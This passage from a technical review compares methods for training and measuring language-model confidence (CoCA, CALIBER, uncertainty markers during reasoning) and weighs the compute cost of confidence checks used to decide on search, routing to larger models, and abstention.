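Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, changed the training target instead. They sampled several answers to each question, measured how much the answers differed in meaning, and converted this into a probability of error. The model then saw one finished answer and was rewarded more the closer its stated uncertainty was to that probability. On factual questions, its ECE was 0.07, compared with 0.16 for a version trained on right-or-wrong marks. On school maths, which was new to both versions, the ECEs were 0.03 and 0.33. Their AUROCs were similar throughout. The weakness is that the target is based on agreement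 between samples, so it teaches the model to be confident in any mistake it makes consistently.

### Training only the estimate made first

In CoCA, a method from Li and colleagues, the model states its confidence before it reasons and answers. It is rewarded for stating a confidence close to the share of its attempts at that question that succeeded. This reward affects only the tokens that state the confidence, and a separate reward for correctness affects only the answer, so the model can't increase its confidence reward by answering badly.

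They trained Qwen2.5 7B on maths alone and compared CoCA with two methods that need finished answers.

| AUROC | Maths | Programming | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCA (before the answer) | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Damani and colleagues' reward (after the answer) | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Agreement between sampled answers | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

Li and colleagues describe these results as broadly comparable, but the gap of 0.12 in maths, the subject the model trained on, is large. Seeing the finished solution made the model's confidence estimates much better in that subject. In the two new subjects, estimates made before the solution were slightly better than those made after it.

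CoCA gives up any chance of telling a good attempt from a bad one, because every attempt at a question has the same target.

### One estimate on each side: CALIBER

CALIBER, from Finlay and colleagues at Cohere, trains a model to state its confidence twice in one reply, before reasoning and again after answering. The target for the first estimate is the model's success rate, and the target for the second is whether that particular answer is correct.

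Suppose a model attempts a question four times and gets it right three times. The success rate is 0.75, so that is the target for all four of the estimates made before reasoning. The target for each later estimate is 1 or 0. Each estimate earns 1 minus the squared distance from its target, and a right answer earns another point. (Every attempt in the correct format also earns a point, which the totals leave out.)

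| Attempt | Confidence before | Reward | Confidence after | Reward | Reward for the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, right | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 | 2.98 |
| 2, right | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.84 | 1 | 2.83 |
| 3, right | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 1 | 2.92 |
| 4, wrong | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.3 | 0.91 | 0 | 1.90 |

The fourth attempt loses no points for its early estimate of 0.85, which was a reasonable forecast for this question. If its estimate after answering had still been high, at 0.9, that estimate would have scored 0.19 instead of 0.91.

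Training compares attempts at the same question. In this example, the rewards for the early estimate differ by at most 0.03, while the rewards for the answer differ by 1, so the early estimate has almost no influence on which attempts training favours. Finlay and colleagues found that these estimates collapsed to a few values. They solved this by first rewarding only the early estimate and the format, for 400 of the 500 training steps with a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 of 500 with a 30-billion-parameter one.

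They trained on 30,000 maths problems with numerical answers, using 32 attempts per problem. They compared CALIBER with simplified versions of four single-estimate methods, including CoCA and Damani and colleagues' reward. The table gives CALIBER's score for the estimate made after answering, then the best score among the four.

| Test questions | 7B: ECE | 7B: AUROC | 30B: ECE | 30B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
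| Maths (as in training) | 0.028 / 0.059 | 0.806 / 0.793 | 0.022 / 0.023 | 0.797 / 0.811 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.093 / 0.127 | 0.585 / 0.622 | 0.025 / 0.090 | 0.731 / 0.733 |
| TriviaQA | 0.082 / 0.121 | 0.809 / 0.840 | 0.111 / 0.119 | 0.857 / 0.868 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.296 / 0.464 | 0.669 / 0.669 | 0.399 / 0.374 | 0.673 / 0.683 |

CALIBER has the lowest ECE in seven of eight cases but the highest AUROC in only one, with one tie. Its probabilities are therefore more accurate, but it doesn't rank answers better. The probabilities are still poor on SimpleQA, where the models got only about 5% right. On the maths problems, accuracy stayed within two points of what the standard reward gave.

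The comparison probably understates how well CoCA works. Finlay and colleagues tested a simplified version that didn't restrict each reward to its own tokens. With it, the 30B model had an ECE of 0.023 and an AUROC of 0.51 on maths, similar to the Flat scores in the earlier ten-answer table. When Li and colleagues removed this restriction from their own method, its AUROC on programming fell from 0.74 to 0.52.

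#### What the two estimates contain

Finlay and colleagues report the average confidence before and after reasoning for right and wrong answers, but they don't report an ECE or AUROC for CALIBER's early estimate.

| Test questions | 7B, right | 7B, wrong | 30B, right | 30B, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.79 → 0.84 | 0.63 → 0.55 | 0.94 → 0.87 | 0.91 → 0.65 |
| GPQA | 0.53 → 0.47 | 0.51 → 0.41 | 0.89 → 0.65 | 0.89 → 0.50 |
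| TriviaQA | 0.64 → 0.81 | 0.51 → 0.54 | 0.90 → 0.80 | 0.89 → 0.53 |
| SimpleQA | 0.43 → 0.47 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.88 → 0.53 | 0.88 → 0.44 |

The larger model's early estimate was about 0.9 whatever the question, even on SimpleQA, so it carried almost no information. Nearly all of the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones came after reasoning. The smaller model's early estimates were more useful on maths and trivia, perhaps because it spent four times as many steps on them. In every row, reasoning widened the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers.

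#### Swapping the targets

To test whether each estimate needs its own target, Finlay and colleagues trained a version with the targets swapped. The original had a lower ECE on all three new subjects for both models. For the 7B model, the gap was largest on SimpleQA (0.30 against 0.53) and smaller on TriviaQA (0.08 against 0.13). On the maths problems, the swapped 7B version did slightly better, with an ECE of 0.024 against 0.028 for the original. The gaps on GPQA and TriviaQA were larger for the 30B model, but the swapped 30B version seems to have had a longer first stage (400 steps instead of 100), which may explain some of the difference.

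Another result fits the argument for matched targets less well. One of the four rival methods asks for confidence only after the answer but trains it on the success rate, which is the wrong target on Finlay and colleagues' account. It had the highest AUROC in five of the six tests on new subjects. This may be because the AUROC was pooled, as Zhou and colleagues showed that a score that only tracks how hard each question is can do very well on that measure. Finlay and colleagues sampled at least three answers to each question but don't report how well CALIBER separates right from wrong answers to the same question, where an estimate made after the answer should have its advantage.

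### Marking doubt along the way

A confidence estimate at the end of the reasoning can't show which step went wrong, and by then the model has committed to an answer. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to write a marker during its reasoning whenever it was unsure of a fact, so that a program could look the fact up. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and earned 0 with it. Under these rewards, the marker gives a higher expected score when the probability p of being right is below about 57%, since 3.5p is then greater than 5p − 2(1 − p).

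The markers appeared throughout the responses instead of clustering at the end. On six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy rose from 18% to 29%, but part of that gain may come from better formatting, because the untrained model gave a final answer in the required form only 59% of the time, while the trained one almost always did.

Guo and colleagues then added a probe that read the model's activations around the first marker to determine whether to search. Together, the marker and probe sent 88% of wrong answers to a search, compared with 15% before training, and 83% of the answers they sent were wrong. If the model was wrong about as often here as on the six sets, searching on every question would have had a precision of about 71%, so 83% is a modest improvement.

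## What each check costs and when it pays

Each check uses generated tokens, adds delay and requires a certain kind of access. Even the check that ranks answers best can be the wrong one to use if these burdens outweigh the harm from the errors it would catch.

| Check | Text the model must generate | Delay | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-only prompt | a short reply | one short call | text |
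| Question-only probe | none | 25–44 milliseconds | internal states, labelled past answers |
| One answer plus a check | the answer and about a tenth more | one full answer | text for a stated percentage, more for P(True) or a probe |
| First-token confidence | the answer | one answer or less | token probabilities |
| Ten samples plus grouping | ten or eleven answers | about one answer if run in parallel, then the comparisons | text, and a second model to compare answers |
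| Long reasoning | about seven times a plain answer | several times longer | text |

*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) timed small predictors that read the internal states of Qwen3 8B. A score took 25–44 milliseconds before the answer, but 58–230 seconds after it because the model first had to write out its solution to a maths problem. The later score had a higher AUROC, 0.884 versus 0.785 on maths and 0.725 versus 0.650 on factual questions. The two predictors learned from different targets, so some of that gain may not come from seeing the answer.

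Those delays are for one question at a time on ordinary software. With a faster program that handled up to 64 answers at once, the model took 0.37 seconds per answer on average, and 3.2 seconds for ten answers to the same question. Agreement among the ten answers gave an AUROC of 0.904 on maths, compared with 0.896 for the best predictor that read a single answer.

Question-only checks save the most time when answers are long. Chen and colleagues timed their Internal Confidence score at 0.3 seconds per school maths problem, while scoring a finished answer by its token probabilities took 25 seconds and semantic entropy took 152. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the token-probability score was more accurate than Internal Confidence and took 2.5 seconds, compared with 0.2. These timings are rough, since another score computed from the same token probabilities took 5.6 seconds.

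First-token confidence needs one answer, while Gabriel and Wang's agreement measure needs that answer and ten more. They therefore put first-token confidence at one eleventh of the generation compute, not counting the second model that groups the samples. First-token confidence was at least as accurate on short factual questions, so there's little reason to sample more answers on such questions if token probabilities are available.

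Sampling several answers takes less computation if the computer processes the question once and reuses the stored result for every sample, as *SATER* (2025) assumes in its formulas for computation. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) found in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* that asking for concise answers made them up to ten times shorter with little loss of accuracy, so ten short answers can take about as much computation as one long one.

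In a preliminary test by Baan and colleagues, turning on Qwen3's reasoning mode used seven times the output tokens and raised accuracy by two points. That is 300 extra answers' worth of tokens for each error avoided. Sampling ten answers uses more tokens than the reasoning mode did, but the samples can be generated in parallel, unlike the steps in a chain of reasoning.

### Spending the extra tokens on a second look

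A system could also use extra tokens to have the model re-examine its work. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared several such methods with plain repeated sampling at the same number of generated tokens. It tested small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 150 questions from each of two maths datasets.

Re-examining an answer never gave the best results. When the 7-billion-parameter model criticised and rewrote its answers to competition problems three times, it used 2,627 tokens per question and got 66.7% right. Taking the most common answer among several samples got 73.0% right using the same number of tokens.

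Another method prompts the model to check whether its answer is correct and retries if the output is no. The smallest model output yes for every question, so the check never changed an answer. On school maths, the method used 323 tokens, about a tenth more than the 292 for a single answer.

Mirzaei also took eight samples and either counted the most common answer or asked the model to pick the best one. Counting was 5 to 17 points more accurate for the two smaller models and one or two points better for the largest, which is within the noise. Asking the model to pick also requires it to read all eight solutions, so it read 1.25 to 1.42 tokens for every token it wrote, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 for plain sampling.

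### A break-even example

The figures in this example are invented. One answer costs 1 unit, and the system sends 30% of questions to a stronger model whichever check it uses.

- The question-only check costs 0.05. The system then writes answers to the 70% of questions it keeps, so it spends 0.75 per question. Uncaught errors remain on 12% of all questions.
- The check after answering costs 0.2 on top of every answer, or 1.2 per question. It leaves 7.5%.
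- Ten samples cost 10 in all and leave 6%.

The table shows the total cost per question for three costs of an error, measured in answers. It leaves out the cost of the stronger model because that is the same in each case.

| Check | An error costs 5 | An error costs 100 | An error costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | **1.35** | 12.75 | 120.75 |
| After one answer | 1.58 | **8.70** | 76.20 |
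| Ten samples | 10.30 | 16.00 | **70.00** |

Checking after the answer takes 0.45 answers' worth of work more per question than checking before it, and prevents 4.5 more errors per hundred questions. It is worthwhile if avoiding an error is worth more than the work of producing 0.45/0.045, or 10, answers. Sampling takes another 8.8 answers' worth of work per question and prevents 1.5 more errors per hundred, so it is worthwhile if avoiding an error is worth more than 8.8/0.015, or about 590, answers.

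If an answer costs a tenth of a cent, those thresholds are one cent and 59 cents. A wrong answer in a pub quiz app probably costs less than 59 cents. A wrong drug dose costs far more, so ten samples are cheap by comparison.

The thresholds depend heavily on the error rates. The gap between 12% and 7.5% is generous, given that Kale's stated judgments usually gained only about 0.04 in AUROC from seeing the answer. If the later check left 11% instead of 7.5%, it would be worthwhile only above 45 answers. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, found that five samples detected a small model's mistakes as well as ten did (an AUROC of 0.865 against 0.862). Using five samples would lower the threshold for sampling to about 250 answers here.

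### Deciding whether to search

According to the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a search helps when the documents remove more uncertainty than they add. Irrelevant or conflicting documents add uncertainty, so searching every time isn't a safe default.

*LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (2025) tested rules that use only the question, with no input from the model that will answer it. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B when it never searches, when it always searches, and when the type of question determines whether it searches.

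| Questions | Never | Always | Question type decides | Share searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% | 49.6% | 88% |
| SQuAD | 17.6% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 97% |
| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 64.0% | 29% |
| 2Wiki (combines facts) | 31.8% | 37.4% | 35.6% | 74% |
| HotpotQA (combines facts) | 28.6% | 41.0% | 39.6% | 88% |
| MuSiQue (combines facts) | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 100% |

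The rule works best on TriviaQA, where searching every time made the model worse. There it skipped 71% of the searches and did slightly better than always searching or never searching. On 2Wiki it skipped a quarter of them and lost 1.8 points. But a rule like this can't detect when a particular model knows an obscure fact.

A probe on the question might be worth running. *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering* (2026) trains probes on the model's internal states to estimate how often a fact appeared in the training data and how much the versions of it disagreed. The system answers directly when the fact looks common and undisputed. It beat never searching by 4.7–5.9% and always searching by 2.1–3.3%. Estimating frequency and disagreement separately is useful because a search may not resolve a disagreement.

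Other systems draft an answer first and search if the draft looks weak. This never takes fewer model calls than always searching, because a system that searches on a share s of questions writes 1 + s answers per question on average instead of one. It does avoid some searching and reading of long documents, so it makes sense when those steps use the most resources.

Checking a drafted answer before searching can save almost no searches. *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) compares many ways of measuring uncertainty in an answer. On the last three question sets in its table, ten of these methods searched on 91–100% of questions and stayed within about a point of the accuracy of always searching. The model gets most of these questions wrong from memory, so a good check sends nearly all of them to a search, and the drafts are wasted.

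Drafting an answer first is more useful when the model knows a fair share of the answers. In *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026), the system searches when the words of its draft were improbable. If it is set to tolerate more uncertainty, it searches less often, but its accuracy on the questions it answers without searching falls steadily.

Guo and colleagues compared two search triggers, the marker their model writes while reasoning and the confidence it gives at the end. They tested both on 500 questions from each of five sets, allowing one search per question. The final confidence worked better overall and led to fewer searches. Both triggers also did better than two older methods that search far more often.

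### Choosing a model

A system can choose a model based on the question alone, or try a small model first and pass the question to another if the answer looks doubtful. According to *RLCascadeRouter* (2026), the first approach commits to a model before seeing any answer, while the second can reconsider but usually tries models in a fixed order.

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, a probe given only the question estimated whether the cheaper option would get a maths problem right. Routing problems based on its estimates matched the 91.2% accuracy of GPT-OSS 20B with medium reasoning, at 17% lower cost.

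Trying the small model several times first can easily cost more than it saves. Suppose the small model writes k answers to every question, the system sends a share r of the questions to the large model, and the large model costs γ times as much per answer. Then the average cost per question, in units of one small-model answer, is k + rγ. This is less than the cost of always using the large model only if γ is greater than k/(1 − r).

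Pishehvar and colleagues tested this on 250 school maths problems with two Gemma 3 models, which have 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. They assumed from its size that the large model costs 12 times as much to run, though real serving costs could differ a good deal. The small model got 37% of the problems right and the large one 48%.

| System | Cost per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always the large model | 12.0 | 48.4% |
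| Ten samples, passing on 56% | 16.7 | 52.8% |
| Five samples, passing on 55% | 11.6 | 52.0% |
| Five samples and token probabilities, passing on 40% | 9.8 | 50.8% |

With ten samples, the system cost 39% more than sending every question to the large model. With five, it cost less and was still more accurate than the large model alone, because the small model solved some problems that the large one got wrong and the system kept those answers.

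They also tried a judgment that needs no new answers from the small model. The system finds similar past questions and takes a vote of their recorded results. On 100 school maths problems, this predicted the small model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.61, compared with 0.87 for agreement among live samples. Passing on the same 40% of questions would cost about 5.4 per question instead of 9.8, but the signal is so weak that it would often pass on the wrong ones.

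Routing a question to the large model helps only when the small model would get it wrong and the large model would get it right. Agreement predicted the small model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.87, but predicted which questions met both conditions with an AUROC of only 0.73. In a small trial on PopQA, both models were wrong on 72% of questions, and Pishehvar and colleagues gave up on routing there. Those questions needed a search because neither model had the facts.

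A simple benchmark can also make a compute-heavy check look more useful than it is. On made-up arithmetic problems, agreement across ten samples reached AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.87 in two runs, but counting the digits and operations in the question reached 0.84 and 0.83 without a model. On the school maths problems, a similar difficulty score reached only 0.65, so the samples did add information there.

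*Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) measured time and energy directly. A system that sent a large model only the 25% of questions on which a small model was least confident took 28–58% less time and 26–63% less energy than using the large model throughout. On easier sets of questions, choosing by confidence was clearly better than choosing at random. On a harder set, with half the questions sent to the large model, accuracy was 20–25%, and choosing by confidence was no better than choosing at random for two of the three model families. A perfect choice of questions would have given 33–36%, so the large model could have helped if the small model's confidence had identified the right questions.

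### Deciding whether to show the answer

This judgment can wait until the system has written its answer, which it has to do anyway. Baan and colleagues show how waiting can help. Their models could answer a question, ask the user to clarify it, or decline. One version of the prompt contained only the question and these options, and the other also contained ten answers the model had sampled.

When Qwen3 14B saw only the question, its ordinary answers were right on 45% of the questions it chose to answer and 20% of those it declined. When it also saw its sampled answers, it chose much better, and the figures were 69% and 12%. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved less, from 63% and 27% to 67% and 20%. Gemini is more consistent, with all ten samples giving the same answer on about half of the questions, so seeing them added less information.

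### A cheap screen, then a closer check

A system can run different checks on different questions. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes designs that first avoid sending small models the groups of questions they rarely get right, then check each answer the small models write. Kale's distilled predictor, which forecasts the later judgment from the question, would suit the first stage, and Gabriel and Wang propose first-token confidence for that stage too.

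In the invented example, suppose the question-only check passes on the most doubtful 20% of questions, the model answers the other 80%, and the check after answering passes on another 10%. The work per question is 0.05 + 0.8 × 1.2, or 1.01 times the work of producing one answer. If 8% of questions still end in an uncaught error, using both checks is best when an error is as bad as the work of producing about 7 to 38 extra answers. If errors matter less than that, the question-only check alone is better, and if they matter more, the system should answer everything and check afterwards.

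The system can also stop in the middle of an answer. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), the system updates its estimate of success at each step, and if the estimate falls below a threshold, it abandons the small model's attempt and calls the larger one. This reached 75% accuracy with 30% less computation than letting the small model finish before deciding.

Zhou and colleagues use the opening of a response to judge how hard the question is and the end to judge the response. Their system samples responses until 32 have a confident first 1,000 tokens or it reaches 256 in total. It then takes a vote, giving more weight to responses with confident endings.

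Across five models, the system reached 79.5% accuracy with 17.6% of the tokens that 256 samples per question would use. A plain vote among all 256 reached 78.7%. Nearly all of the token reduction came from stopping early on easy questions, which lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, and the weighted vote then raised it by 1.1. The system still used about as many tokens per question as 45 full responses, which is sensible only where a wrong answer would have serious consequences.
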